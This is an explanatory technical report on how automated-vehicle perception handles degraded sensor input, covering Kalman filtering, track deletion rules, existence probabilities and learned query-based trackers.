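# How learned perception behaves when sensor input degrades, and whether it keeps stale tracks

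## How a machine perceives, remembers and forgets objects

In an automated vehicle or a mobile robot, perception turns sensor readings into a description of which objects are nearby, where they are and how they are moving. The computer repeats this process several times a second, often ten, and carries part of each result over to the next. This is a kind of memory, and it fills small gaps when the sensors work well. As the sensors get worse, more of the description depends on what they reported a moment ago, which may no longer be true.

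### From sensor to brake

An automated car is travelling thirty metres behind another car, both at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). It commonly detects the car ahead with three types of sensor, or modalities. Software can use a camera's images to tell a car from a van and see whether the brake lights are on. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to produce a cloud of points with accurate distances. Radar does something similar with radio waves, and its picture is coarser, but it directly measures how fast an object approaches or recedes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives these different strengths as a reason the robotaxi company uses all three, and adds that radar works through rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view.

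A detector turns these readings into detections. A detection is an object reported from the current sensor reading alone, as a box with a position, a class ("car") and a confidence score. The detector is now usually a learned perception module, which is a neural network trained to find objects in sensor readings. The open-source driving software Autoware is a convenient example because its developers document every stage. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes 3D detection that relies mainly on such networks, alongside a simpler method that groups neighbouring lidar points.

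A tracker links detections made at different times into tracks. A track is the system's running estimate of one object's identity, position and motion. At each step, the tracker predicts where every tracked object should now be, matches the predictions to the new detections, corrects the matched tracks, and decides which tracks to start and which to end. Autoware does this with an engineered tracking filter, in which engineers specify the motion model, the sensor model and the update rule. The filter belongs to the Kalman family, which weighs each prediction against each new measurement. A survey by Adžemović (2025), *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking*, found that detecting objects first and linking the detections afterwards is still the dominant approach. Learned trackers are now also found in industry. Sun (2025), in *Building Towards End-to-End Machine Learning Autonomy*, describes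 one at the driverless-car company Motional, where a single network matches detections, estimates motion and decides when a track should end.

The remaining stages use the tracks. Prediction estimates where the car ahead will go next; Autoware's default method derives the likely paths from the lanes in a stored map. Planning chooses a path and a speed. Control turns that plan into steering and braking commands, according to the review *Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception* (Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues, 2023). If the car ahead slows down, the speed recorded in its track drops, its predicted path gets shorter, the planner lowers the planned speed, and the brakes come on. An error in the track passes through the same stages.

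Companies differ in which parts of a driving system are learned and which are engineered, and the learned share is growing. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one network that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time into objects and learned features, a second that predicts what other road users will do and proposes trajectories, and a separate onboard layer that checks the proposals. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are going further, with networks that take in raw sensor data and output steering commands. Such a network may contain no list of tracks that an engineer could inspect, but it still needs some record of the last few seconds, whatever its design.

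### Why any system needs a memory

Speed is one of those reasons, because a single image or lidar scan shows where the car ahead is but doesn't directly measure how fast it is going. Radar does, but only for motion towards or away from the sensor. Other motion has to be estimated by comparing positions at different times, and the estimate is less accurate when those times are close together. If each measured position can be off by 0.3 metres, the estimated speed can be off by 6 metres per second when the scans are a tenth of a second apart, but by only 0.6 metres per second when they are a second apart.

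Detectors also miss objects in plain view. *Immortal Tracker* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared several trackers on Waymo's public driving recordings. All the trackers that used detections from a strong lidar detector of the time missed about a third of the labelled vehicles, including hard cases. Newer detectors do better, but none detects every object in every frame.

Occlusion can also hide a car that is still on the road ahead, as when a van pulls in between or the road bends behind a wall. In one recording that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the detector loses a vehicle for thirteen frames, a little over a second, and then reports it again.

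A tracker bridges such gaps by coasting, which means carrying a track forward by prediction when no new detection supports it. Sun uses the word specifically for extending the life of occluded tracks, because these give weaker signals and need more time. A tracker also needs a rule for ending a track. According to *Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024), the most common rule ends a track after a set number of steps without a matching detection. Wang and colleagues put the usual number below five. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), the paper that introduced Waymo's public recordings, used a running score instead. Each matching detection adds its confidence to the track's score, up to a ceiling of 3, and each miss subtracts 0.3. A track at the ceiling therefore reaches zero after ten misses, or about one second. The documentation of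 Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* also gives one second as the default lifetime.

Counts and scores like these don't reflect why the detections stopped. The car may have turned off the road, or spray may have covered the lens.

### Four kinds of degraded input

Sensor degradation is any loss of input quality, from a little noise to a dead sensor. It matters most when no human is ready to take over. Ploter (2025) points out in the master's thesis *Eyes Wide Shut* that the industry standard for driving automation requires the more highly automated vehicles to handle a system failure and come to a safe stop without human help. Four kinds of degradation are worth distinguishing, partly because some are much harder to notice than others.

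*Corrupted* input arrives on time, but its content is damaged. Ploter lists glare and darkness as causes for cameras, and heavy rain or snow for lidar. He also lists heavy precipitation for radar, which is a reason not to treat radar as immune to weather.

*Missing* input does not arrive. If a camera cable works loose, for example, the system has no picture of one side of the vehicle. Missing input is the easiest kind of degraded input to notice, provided that some part of the software checks for it.

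*Late* input is sound but old. People who stream a football match know the effect: the neighbours cheer before the goal appears on the screen. Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*, engineers at the robotaxi company Zoox, define the staleness of a camera as

staleness = (capture time the image should have) − (capture time of the image received),

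where the image "should" match the newest data from the other sensors. Perfectly synchronised clocks do not prevent it, because processing and transmission take varying amounts of time after capture. In their example the vehicle drives at 30 miles per hour past two stationary vehicles, and the camera image is 0.2 seconds old. The vehicle has moved about 2.7 metres in that time, so the lidar points no longer fall on the same vehicles in the image. A network that combines the two has to work from data that contradict each other.

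*Frozen* input repeats the same reading. A frozen frame gets older every second, whereas late data stay roughly the same age. Each copy looks flawless, but if the car ahead brakes after the freeze, the picture still shows it thirty metres away with its brake lights off.

Software design can turn one kind of sensor failure into another. Autoware offers a detector that combines camera and lidar data and uses the last image it received from each camera, even when that image is old. If a camera drops out, the network therefore receives the same input as if the camera had frozen. Autoware's developers advise against this sort of camera-lidar detector where camera data often drop out. Further down the chain, the tracker publishes tracks on a timer, ten times a second, and fills in predictions when a detection result is lost. This is useful, but it means that a steady stream of tracks does not prove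 that detections are arriving steadily.

### What can go wrong, and what a longer memory changes

Degraded input can lead to three errors. The system may drop an object that is there, keep an object that is not there or has moved elsewhere, or track an object in the right place but keep a wrong judgement about it. Adžemović lists the first two under their standard names in tracking research, false negatives and false positives, along with identity switches (two tracks swap objects) and localization errors (the box is in slightly the wrong place). His list does not include the wrong judgement, and tracking scores mostly do not measure it.

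How long a tracker keeps an undetected object in memory is a trade-off between losing objects that are still there and keeping ones that have gone. If spray hides the car thirty metres ahead from the detector for half a second, a tracker with a 0.2-second memory deletes the track, and the planner treats the road as clear for the next 0.3 seconds. A tracker with a one-second memory keeps the track through the gap. But if the car turns into a side street just as the detector loses it, the tracker with the shorter memory clears the road after 0.2 seconds, while the other keeps the track for a full second. In that time the automated vehicle travels 20 metres and may brake unnecessarily.

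In a third case, worse than either of these, the car is still there but brakes at 6 metres per second squared while out of sight. A tracker that assumes constant speed makes a position error of ½ × 6 × t² metres, where t is the time in seconds since the last detection. The error is 12 centimetres after 0.2 seconds and 3 metres after one second, by which time the track is also 6 metres per second too fast. The planner still has the car in its list but overestimates the gap to it.

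In *3D Multi-Object Tracking*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured the trade-off in how long to keep a track without a detection. They ran a Kalman filter on the output of a learned lidar detector and varied only this limit. They used KITTI, a public set of driving recordings with ten frames per second. The counts are for cars, summed over all frames.

| Survival without a detection | Missed cars | False cars |
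|---|---|---|
| 1 frame (0.1 s) | 964 | 380 |
| 2 frames (0.2 s) | 788 | 365 |
| 3 frames (0.3 s) | 775 | 503 |

Going from one frame to two reduces both missed cars and false ones. Adding a third frame prevents 13 more misses but adds 138 false cars. Using more frames therefore doesn't always trade one error for the other, and two frames was the best setting on these data.

That number does not carry over to fog or a failing camera. If a detector misses a visible car in one frame out of ten, and each miss is independent, three misses in a row happen once in a thousand times, so ending the track is reasonable. Under degraded input the misses are not independent, because whatever hid the car in this frame will probably hide it in the next. A run of misses is then weak evidence that the car has left. A tracker that correctly remembers a hidden car can also lose points in the count of false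 cars, because under Adžemović's definitions an object that is out of view has no correct position to match.

Wang and colleagues avoided part of this trade-off with a tracker that never deletes a track but reports only those that match a detection in the current frame. Compared with an otherwise identical tracker that deleted tracks after two frames without a match, it cut identity errors for vehicles from 0.25% to 0.01%. False positives stayed at 10.2%, and the share of missed vehicles barely changed, from 33.5% to 33.4%. This is expected, because the tracker recognises a car when it reappears but sends the planner nothing while the car is hidden. Deciding whether to send the planner a track with no matching detection still involves the same trade-off.

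### Three things that can be stale

The word "stale" covers three different faults, and much of the confusion in this subject comes from running them together.

*Stale input* is sensor data that describes an earlier moment than the system assumes. The usual cases are late and frozen frames. The fault is already in the data before any network or filter processes it.

A *stale track* is a track that the system keeps even though it no longer matches the object or the object has gone. The system kept one for the car that turned into the side street. Stale input can produce a stale track, but so can fresh input if the system has a long memory.

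A *stale interpretation* is a judgement about the scene that the system keeps after the evidence for it has gone or changed. For example, if the car ahead breaks down and stops, every sensor may report its correct position ten times a second. But if the software still treats the car as part of flowing traffic, the planner will predict that it will move out of the way. A check on timestamps or positions would find no fault, because the data is current and every track is in the right place.

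Delaying a camera feed tests how a perception system responds to stale input, but it may reveal nothing about how long the system keeps tracks after their objects are gone. A count of false tracks does not include an interpretation of them.

The evidence starts with theory. An engineered filter's equations determine what it does when measurements stop, while the behavior of a learned system, such as one that passes a vector for each object from frame to frame, depends on its training. The next kind is experiments that corrupt images and lidar scans, which mostly measure lost accuracy. A smaller number of experiments make input late, frozen or missing. Other studies compare learned and engineered trackers directly on the same data, test whether a system's stated uncertainty rises as its input gets worse, or examine runtime monitors, which are components that watch for failure during operation.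 The last kind is investigations of deployed vehicles, including some that crashed. These are more realistic than the experiments, but they cover few cases and offer little control over other factors.

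## What an engineered tracking filter does when measurements stop

When detections stop, an engineered tracking filter follows rules its designers set in advance. It moves each track forward with a motion model and widens the uncertainty around it. A separate calculation lowers the probability that the object is still there, though many trackers use a simple count of missed detections instead. You can work out both the uncertainty and the probability by hand for a car thirty metres ahead, but both depend on parameters that fog or a dirty lens can make wrong.

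### Predict and update

The Kalman filter stores an estimate and a covariance for each track. The estimate, x̂, is a column of numbers, here the car's position along the road and its speed. The covariance, P, is a matrix that gives the uncertainty of that estimate. Its diagonal entries are the variances of position and speed, and its other entries describe how errors in the two vary together.

The prediction step moves both forward by Δt seconds:

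x̂⁻ = F x̂

P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q

The raised minus marks a value from before the next measurement. F is the motion model. For a car at constant speed, F adds speed × Δt to the position and leaves the speed unchanged. Fᵀ is the matrix F with its rows and columns swapped. Q is the process noise, the variance that engineers add at each step because no driver holds a speed exactly.

A detection z then corrects the prediction:

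y = z − H x̂⁻

S = H P⁻ Hᵀ + R

K = P⁻ Hᵀ S⁻¹

x̂ = x̂⁻ + K y

P = (I − K H) P⁻

H selects the part of the state that the sensor measures, here the position. The innovation y is the gap between the detection and the prediction. R is the variance of the measurement noise, S is the innovation's predicted variance, S⁻¹ is the inverse of S, and I is the identity matrix. The gain K sets how far the estimate moves towards the detection. If the predicted position has a variance of 0.25 m² and detections are typically off by 0.3 metres, R is 0.09 m², S is 0.34 m² and the position gain is about 0.74. A detection 0.4 metres short of the prediction then moves the estimate back by 0.29 metres, and the position variance falls to 0.07 m².

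The detection z does not appear in the formulas for S, K or P, so the stated uncertainty depends on how many detections have arrived and on the matrices the engineers chose, not on what the detections contained. If a smeared lens triples the detector's errors, P stays as small as before unless somebody changes R. R is often a rule of thumb, because detectors typically give no uncertainty for individual coordinates, as Adžemović notes. Some newer trackers learn R from data, and KalmanNet uses a neural network to compute K.

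When no detection arrives, the filter skips the update. Coasting is the prediction step, repeated.

### The car ahead, unseen for two seconds

Both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second when spray hides the one in front. At the last detection its position has a variance of 0.25 m² (a standard deviation of half a metre), its speed has a variance of 0.25 m²/s², and there is no covariance between the two. The engineers have modelled changes of speed as white-noise acceleration, meaning random pushes that are independent from one instant to the next. Its strength, q, is 1 m²/s³, so the pushes add 1 m²/s² to the variance of the speed every second. After t seconds without a detection,

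position variance = 0.25 + 0.25 t² + q t³/3

The first term is the original uncertainty about position. The second comes from the original uncertainty about speed, since a speed error of half a metre per second adds half a metre of position error every second. The third is the accumulated effect of the pushes.

These figures are reasonable if the driver ahead holds a steady speed. The table compares them with the true error in the earlier example, where the driver brakes at 6 metres per second squared while out of sight.

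| Time since last detection | Stated standard deviation | Error if the car brakes | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.5 m | 0.12 m | 0.2 |
| 0.5 s | 0.6 m | 0.75 m | 1.3 |
| 1 s | 0.9 m | 3 m | 3.3 |
| 2 s | 2.0 m | 12 m | 6.1 |

After two seconds the track still puts the car 30 metres ahead, give or take 2 metres, but the real gap is 18 metres. On a bell curve, an error of 3.3 standard deviations should occur about once in a thousand cases and one of 6.1 about once in a billion. Hard braking is much more common than that, especially in weather that blinds a detector. The stated uncertainty is accurate only if the motion model allows for the manoeuvre.

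Raising q only partly solves the problem. To keep the braking error within two standard deviations, q must be about 5 after one second and 13 after two, because the error grows with t² while the standard deviation grows roughly with t to the power 1.5. No fixed q therefore covers hard braking of every length. A high q also increases uncertainty in ordinary traffic. With q at 13, the position estimate for a car that has done nothing unusual has a standard deviation of 2.2 metres after one second out of sight.

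The prediction also inherits any error in the speed estimate from when the detections stopped. In *ROBMOT*, Nagy, Hassan and colleagues (2025) noticed that the estimated positions of parked cars drifted once something hid the cars. They traced the drift to the learned lidar detector, whose boxes jitter slightly around a stationary car. The filter treated this jitter as motion and extrapolated it. Their filter also estimates acceleration, which makes the drift worse, since a false acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared moves the predicted position by about 6 metres in five seconds. To reduce the drift, they measured the detector's scatter against labelled positions and added that variance to S, so that the filter follows each detection less closely. The scatter differs between detectors, so it has to be measured for each one. It presumably also differs between clear and foggy days,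 but their correction uses one value for all conditions.

An attacker can produce the same effect on purpose. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) showed on recorded driving video that a few manipulated camera frames can leave a tracker with a track that moves in the wrong direction. After the images return to normal, the wrong track coasts until the deletion rule ends it, because the delay meant to preserve tracks of hidden cars also preserves false ones. With the settings they took from earlier work, this delay is two seconds.

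### Several motion models at once

Since no single motion model fits both cruising and braking, engineers often run more than one. The interacting multiple model filter, or IMM, runs a Kalman filter for each model and keeps a probability μ for each. At every step it first blends the filters' estimates, in proportion to the chance that the car has switched from one kind of motion to another. Each filter then predicts and updates as usual, and the probabilities change according to

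new μ(j) ∝ L(j) × Σᵢ π(i→j) μ(i)

Here π(i→j) is the chance, fixed by the engineers, of a switch from model i to model j during the step. L(j) is the likelihood of the detection under model j, which is high if that model's prediction was close to the detection. The output is the average of the filters' estimates, weighted by μ. *Multiple Model Poisson Multi-Bernoulli Mixture Filter for Maneuvering Targets* (2019) applies the same idea in a tracker that also estimates whether an object exists.

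An IMM helps most if the car was already braking when it disappeared. A few detections are then enough to shift the probability to the braking model, and the track coasts with the right deceleration. (It also needs a rule for what happens at standstill. A car that brakes from 20 metres per second stops after 3.3 seconds, and a plain constant-deceleration model would then send it backwards.)

If the braking starts after the car has disappeared, the filter has no likelihoods, so L drops out of the formula and the model probabilities drift towards long-run values that depend only on the switching chances. Suppose that after one second the braking model has a probability of 0.1 and places the car 3 metres further back than the cruising model. The averaged estimate moves back by 0.3 metres, and the disagreement between the models adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 3² = 0.81 m² to the variance. The standard deviation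 rises from 0.9 to 1.3 metres, and the true position of a braking car is now 2.1 standard deviations from the estimate instead of 3.3. The larger standard deviation reflects the uncertainty better, but the planner still receives a position that is 2.7 metres wrong.

### Recognising the car when it returns

When the tracker matches detections to tracks, a gate rules out implausible pairs. The statistical version computes

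d² = yᵀ S⁻¹ y

and rejects the pair if d, the Mahalanobis distance, is above a limit. With one measured number, d is simply the innovation divided by its expected standard deviation.

The car that braked out of sight reappears after one second, and its detection lies 3 metres short of the prediction. With S = 0.83 + 0.09 = 0.92 m², d is 3.1, so a gate set at three standard deviations rejects the match. The tracker starts a second track for the same car, while the first coasts on, too far away and 6 metres per second too fast. The filter's overconfidence during the gap has left a stale track, even though the sensor is working again.

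With a slightly wider gate, the filter matches the detection to the track and corrects more of the position error than the speed error. The update removes 2.7 of the 3 metres of position error but only 2.4 of the 6 metres per second of speed error, because the filter can correct speed only through its covariance with position. The track is still 3.6 metres per second too fast until more detections arrive.

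With a statistical gate, lost tracks become easier to match than active ones, because S grows as a track coasts, which reduces d for every detection nearby. Adžemović gives this as the reason the Mahalanobis distance has become less popular. For example, a detection 2 metres from both a fresh track (standard deviation 0.6 metres) and a long-lost one (2 metres) scores 3.3 against the first and 1.0 against the second, so it is assigned to the lost track. SORT, the simple tracker from which many later ones descend, instead requires the predicted and detected boxes to overlap by a minimum amount. This gate has the opposite fault, because it does not widen however long the object has been out of sight.

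### Rules for ending a track

The covariance P grows while a track coasts without measurements. It describes the uncertainty about where the car is, assuming the car is still present, so it cannot show that the car has gone. Ending a track requires a separate rule, and the usual limits on missed matches vary widely. By default, SORT ends a track after one frame without a match, while the settings Jia and colleagues used allow sixty.

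*Analyzing Track Management Strategies for Multi Object Tracking in Cooperative Autonomous Driving* compared four rules in simulated traffic where some vehicles share their detections. The best was a running score, much like the one used on Waymo's recordings. After tuning, the score falls by 0.075 per time step and the threshold is 0.7, so a track with a confidence of 0.95 becomes inactive at the fourth miss. Nagy and colleagues drop a track when its position uncertainty in either direction exceeds 4 metres. If that means a standard deviation, the car in the worked example would last about 3.4 seconds. Both rules sensibly keep well-established tracks longer and remove poorly supported ones quickly. But they treat a car that has vanished from an open road the same as one behind a lorry, if both tracks were equally good beforehand.

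None of these rules includes the detection probability, p, which is the chance that the detector reports an object that is really there. Two closely related methods do. The first keeps a log-likelihood ratio for each track, a running score for how much better the detections fit a real object than a series of false alarms. Tralie, Hineman and colleagues (2017) write in *Geometric Cross-Modal Comparison of Heterogeneous Sensor Data* that multiple-hypothesis trackers, which keep several rival explanations of the same detections, use scores of this kind to discard the weaker explanations. In the usual form, each missed detection adds ln(1 − p) to the score. If p is, say, 0.9 on a clear day and 0.2 in thick fog, a miss adds −2.3 on the clear day and −0.22 in the fog, so about ten misses in the fog lower the score as much as one on the clear day.

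The second method computes the existence probability, r, directly. After a miss,

r becomes r(1 − p) / (1 − rp)

*Gaussian implementation of the multi-Bernoulli mixture filter* (2019) gives an equivalent formula. It also shows that if p is the same everywhere, a miss leaves the estimated position and its covariance unchanged. The miss then affects only the estimate of whether the car exists, while the estimate of where it is changes as time passes.

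The formula is easier to follow in terms of odds, since each miss multiplies the odds that the car is there by 1 − p. If r starts at 0.95, the odds are 19 to 1. With p at 0.9, three successive misses lower r to 0.66, 0.16 and 0.02, and the tracker can then safely drop the car. If fog cuts p to 0.2 and the tracker uses the new value, r is still 0.91 after three misses and 0.67 after ten. If the tracker keeps using 0.9 in that fog, it drops the car after three misses, even though the probability that the car is there is still 0.91.

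A correct value of p does not make the answer comfortable. If the car really has turned off the road, r takes three frames to fall below 0.1 in clear weather and 24 frames, or 2.4 seconds, in the fog. The stale track lasts longer because the evidence really is weaker. At the extreme, a dead sensor has a p of zero and r does not fall at all. The only thing that lowers it then is the prediction step, which *An Overview of Particle Methods for Random Finite Set Models* (2016) gives as

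r⁻ = p_b(1 − r) + p_s r

where p_b is the chance that an object appears during the step and p_s the chance that an existing one stays. With p_s at 0.99 per tenth of a second and births ignored, a track that starts at 0.95 still has an existence probability of 0.57 after five blind seconds. By then its position uncertainty is so wide that the planner can do little with it except slow down.

Detection probability, p, can also vary from place to place, and then a miss gives information about the object's position. *Split Happens!* (2022) treats the case where p depends on the sensor's field of view. Suppose a car, if it exists, is equally likely to be in the open, where p is 0.9, or behind a parked van, where p is zero. After one miss, the chance that it is behind the van, if it exists, rises from 50% to 91%. The probability that it exists falls only from 0.95 to 0.91, whereas it would fall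 to 0.66 if the van were not a possible hiding place. A tracker can calculate how p varies with the field of view from geometry. Fog and dirt are harder to account for because their effect on the detector has to be measured first.

In *Bernoulli Filtering for Multi-Sensor Tracking with Thresholded Measurements*, Zetterqvist, Gustafsson and Hendeby (2026) measured how much knowing p improves tracking. They simulated a single target that appears and later disappears, and four directional radio receivers that report a signal only when it exceeds a threshold. One filter computed p from the target's position and the true threshold, another used a fixed 0.9, and a third estimated p from the detections as they arrived. On a measure that combines position error, misses and false alarms, the first filter's error was 53.9% lower than the second's and 35.7% lower than the third's. Estimating p therefore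 gave about half the improvement over the fixed value that computing it did.

In the same simulation, Zetterqvist and colleagues found that errors in the assumed threshold hurt the filter in both directions. Setting it too low, which makes p too high, led the filter to count missing detections from receivers pointing the wrong way as evidence against the target, while setting it too high led the filter to treat real detections as false alarms. The simulated data came from the same model that the best filter used, so 53.9% is probably close to the most anyone could expect, and radio receivers are quite different from a lidar network in the rain. The direction of the effect still follows from the formula.

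### Misses that come in runs

The formula for r is correct only if the misses are independent, and misses caused by fog or spray are not. A learned detector often misses several frames in a row even in clear weather, because its input hardly changes from one frame to the next.

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, built a tracker that accounts for detector failures lasting several frames. Each track has a hidden property, "detectable" or "not detectable". A detectable object has the usual detection probability, and an undetectable one has a detection probability of zero. Objects switch between the two at random, but slowly enough for failures to persist. In their example from the KITTI recordings, a lidar detector loses a car for three frames and then finds it again, probably because the car is far away and its black paint absorbs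 the laser light. The three misses lower the car's existence probability from 0.999 to 0.11 if misses are modeled as independent, each with a 5% chance, but only to 0.875 if the model includes persistence.

The second figure follows from their settings, which make an object detectable 95% of the time in the long run and halve any departure from that level at each frame. The calculation also assumes that the detector never misses a detectable object. A car that the detector has just reported is certainly detectable, so one frame later the chance that it is still detectable is 97.5%, and a miss has a probability of 0.025. The miss shows that the car, if it exists, has become undetectable. One frame later the chance that it has recovered is only 47.5%, so a second miss has a probability of 0.525, and so does a third. Multiplying the odds of 999 to 1 by 0.025 × 0.525 × 0.525 gives an existence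 probability of 0.87, with nearly all of the fall in the odds coming from the first miss.

The result depends heavily on how long failures last. At the published setting, ten misses would reduce r to 0.07. If a departure takes one second to halve, ten misses leave r at 0.65. Someone still has to choose this halving time, and a value that suits misses caused by black paint is unlikely to suit those caused by a fog bank.

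Modelling detectability improved tracking only slightly in tests. On ten KITTI scenes, Motro and Ghosh scored their tracker with MOTA, which deducts misses, false objects and identity switches from a perfect 100. Removing detectability lowered the score from 86.6 to 86.4 with a strong detector and from 74.7 to 73.4 with a weaker one. Removing the model of persistent false detections lowered the scores much more, to 81.4 and 60.6. They attribute the small drop with the strong detector to the tracker already allowing for occlusion, which left few unexpected misses. That is plausible, but it also limits what the test can show. The recordings were not deliberately degraded, so they contain little of the long, shared failure for which modelling detectability should matter most.

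The standard model, as Motro and Ghosh describe it, also assumes that misses are independent between objects as well as over time. That assumption fails when a single fault causes many misses. If a detector loses twelve cars in the same frame, a tracker built on that model lowers each car's existence probability separately, whereas a human observer would suspect the sensor. Their detectability property does not fix this, because it is separate for each track.

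### Checking the stated uncertainty

Whether P is honest is a question that engineers can test. If they know the true state x, from a simulation or from labelled recordings, they can compute the normalised estimation error squared, or NEES:

NEES = (x − x̂)ᵀ P⁻¹ (x − x̂)

If a filter's model is right, its NEES averages n, the number of quantities in the state. The worked example has two, so the average should be 2, and 95% of values should be below 6. When the car has braked unseen for one second, the errors are 3 metres and 6 metres per second, and NEES is about 30. A filter is overconfident if its average NEES is well above n, and too cautious if the average is well below n.

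On the road nobody knows the true state. The normalised innovation squared, or NIS, uses the detection instead:

NIS = yᵀ S⁻¹ y

NIS should average m, the number of measured quantities. For a single measured position, the mean over ten updates should fall between 0.32 and 2.05 in 95% of cases. Values below this range deserve as much attention as values above it. For example, if the camera has frozen while both cars hold the same speed, every detection repeats the last one, the innovations shrink towards zero and NIS falls well below its expected range. A check that only looks for large errors would miss this fault.

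NIS has two limitations. It requires a detection, so it can't be computed during a gap, and the first value after the gap comes too late to help. It is also the same quantity as the d² in the gate, so the gate tends to reject the detections that would show the filter is overconfident. NIS values from the accepted matches alone can therefore look normal even when the filter is overconfident. Engineers who rely on NIS need to log the rejected pairs too.

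### What the theory guarantees

If the motion and the measurements are linear, the noise is Gaussian and independent over time, and F, H, Q, R and the starting values are correct, then x̂ and P are the exact mean and covariance of the car's state given every detection so far. Under these conditions, no other estimator has a smaller mean squared error. Without the Gaussian assumption, the filter still has the smallest mean squared error of any linear estimator.

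The theorem also covers gaps of any length, provided the reason for the gap has nothing to do with what the car is doing. A loose cable meets this condition, but a car turning into a side street does not, nor does spray that blinds the lidar and also makes the car's driver brake. For the existence probability, the detection, survival and birth probabilities and the false alarm rate must also be right, and the misses must be independent unless the tracker models how they depend on each other.

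Two weaker properties hold even when the filter's parameters are wrong. First, as long as Q is greater than zero, the position variance of a coasting track in the constant-speed model grows at every step and without limit. It may still grow too slowly, as it does for the braking car. Second, a tracker that counts misses has a hard limit on how long it can coast, whatever the cause of the gap. Engineers can confirm both properties from the design before the vehicle drives.

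Both properties depend on the tracker registering that a detection is missing. If the image freezes and keeps producing the same detection, the tracker records a match in every frame. These matches hold P down and reset the count of misses, so the track can persist for as long as the freeze lasts.

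## How learned perception carries the past forward

A learned perception module also needs a memory, but engineers don't define what its contents mean. They choose its form, its size and, in most designs, when an entry expires. Training determines what the network stores and how much weight it gives the old contents relative to a new image. Most designs use one of four forms: a vector for each tracked object, a queue of vectors from recent frames, a grid of the surroundings seen from above, or a bank of past video frames.

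### A vector for each object

The first form comes from DETR, a detector that searches an image with a set of vectors called object queries. Each query goes through layers of attention, an operation that compares the query with parts of the image and mixes in features from the parts that match best. The detector predicts a box and a class score from the resulting vector. The same vector can also start the search in the next frame, and researchers then call it a track query.

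*MOTR* (Zeng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) describes the full life cycle of a track query. The first frame has only object queries, one of which detects the car ahead. If its class score is above an entrance threshold, MOTR keeps its vector as a track query. In the next frame, the network processes track queries and object queries together. The track query gives the car's new box, while attention between the queries prevents an object query from detecting the same car again. MOTR needs no separate matching step because the same query represents the car throughout. Another attention layer then combines the query's new vector with the previous one and passes the result to the next frame. MOTR removes a track query once its score has been below an exit threshold for M frames in a row.

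That last step is the count of misses used in engineered trackers. The network computes the score, but a person chooses the threshold and M. In *TrackFormer*, Meinhardt, Kirillov and colleagues (2021) use a similar rule. A track whose score drops below 0.4 disappears from the output, but the network keeps processing its query for up to five frames and restores the track if the score recovers. They chose both numbers by testing combinations on videos of pedestrians. Newer trackers still use such counts. *UGO* (2026), which follows objects by the pixels they cover, ends a track after ten consecutive frames in which it finds none.

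When fog hides the car, a Kalman filter receives no detection and skips the update. A basic track query is still updated, because an image still arrives and the network rewrites the query's vector with whatever features the fog provides. The next search starts from that altered vector. *Calibrating Track-Query Updates at Test Time for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) notes that an error in one update can therefore affect the identity match in later frames. It also describes a successor that suppresses the update when a prediction looks unreliable, which is close to the Kalman filter's skipped step. Other successors address different weaknesses. MeMOTR adds a longer memory and MOTRv2 adds hints from a separate detector, according to *Probing Association Instability with Track-State Perturbations for Clip-Level Active Learning* (2026), while *TAQ-MOTR* (2026) reworks the object queries.

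Neither of the two original trackers corrects for the vehicle's own motion, because both work in image coordinates. TrackFormer starts its search at the centre of the tracked car's last box. Meinhardt and colleagues vary the time between frames during training to imitate camera movement, so that the network learns to find objects that have shifted.

Training also determines what a low score means. TrackFormer learns from pairs of frames, and if an object in the first is missing from the second, its correct label is "background", whether the object has left or is hidden. The score therefore measures whether the object is visible rather than whether it still exists, and only the five-frame window distinguishes a short occlusion from a departure. MOTR learns from clips of up to five frames. Zeng and colleagues found too few examples of objects leaving, so they insert false track queries into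 the training clips to teach the network to give them low scores.

### Queues of past queries

StreamPETR, a detector for vehicles with several cameras, keeps a queue of queries from the last four frames, with 256 queries per frame (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *Exploring Object-Centric Temporal Modeling for Efficient Multi-View 3D Object Detection*). For each query, it stores the vector, the object's centre and velocity, the time gap, and the vehicle's own position and orientation. Each new frame adds the 256 queries with the highest class scores and pushes out the oldest frame. On nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings labelled twice a second, four labelled frames cover about two seconds.

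Before using an old centre, StreamPETR converts it to the vehicle's current coordinates:

aligned centre = E(now)⁻¹ × E(then) × old centre

E is the matrix that describes the vehicle's pose. This conversion is exact geometry, but it treats every object as stationary. The network accounts for the object's own movement separately, using the velocity, the time gap and the change of pose to compute a scaling and a shift of the stored vector. The accuracy of this second correction depends on training.

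Because StreamPETR ranks queries instead of comparing them with a threshold, it adds 256 of them to its queue each frame, even when the image is black. Four black frames therefore push out every entry from before the blackout. The information in those entries can last longer, because queries from the previous frame also take part in the new search, and those that rank among the top 256 again re-enter the queue as new entries.

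StreamPETR's queue improves detection but does not maintain tracks. According to *Bridging Perspectives* (2025), a separate step matches detections to tracks by position and moves unmatched tracks forward at their estimated velocity. The complete system has both a learned memory and an engineered one, and either could retain a car that is no longer there.

*Sparse4D v3* (Lin, Pei and colleagues, 2023) combines the two. It carries 600 candidates from frame to frame, each with a feature vector, a box, a velocity and a confidence. It shifts each box to account for the vehicle's motion and the object's own velocity. A candidate receives an identity when its confidence reaches 0.25 and keeps it for as long as it stays among the 600. If the network's new confidence for a candidate is low, the stored confidence falls to no less than 0.6 times its previous value.

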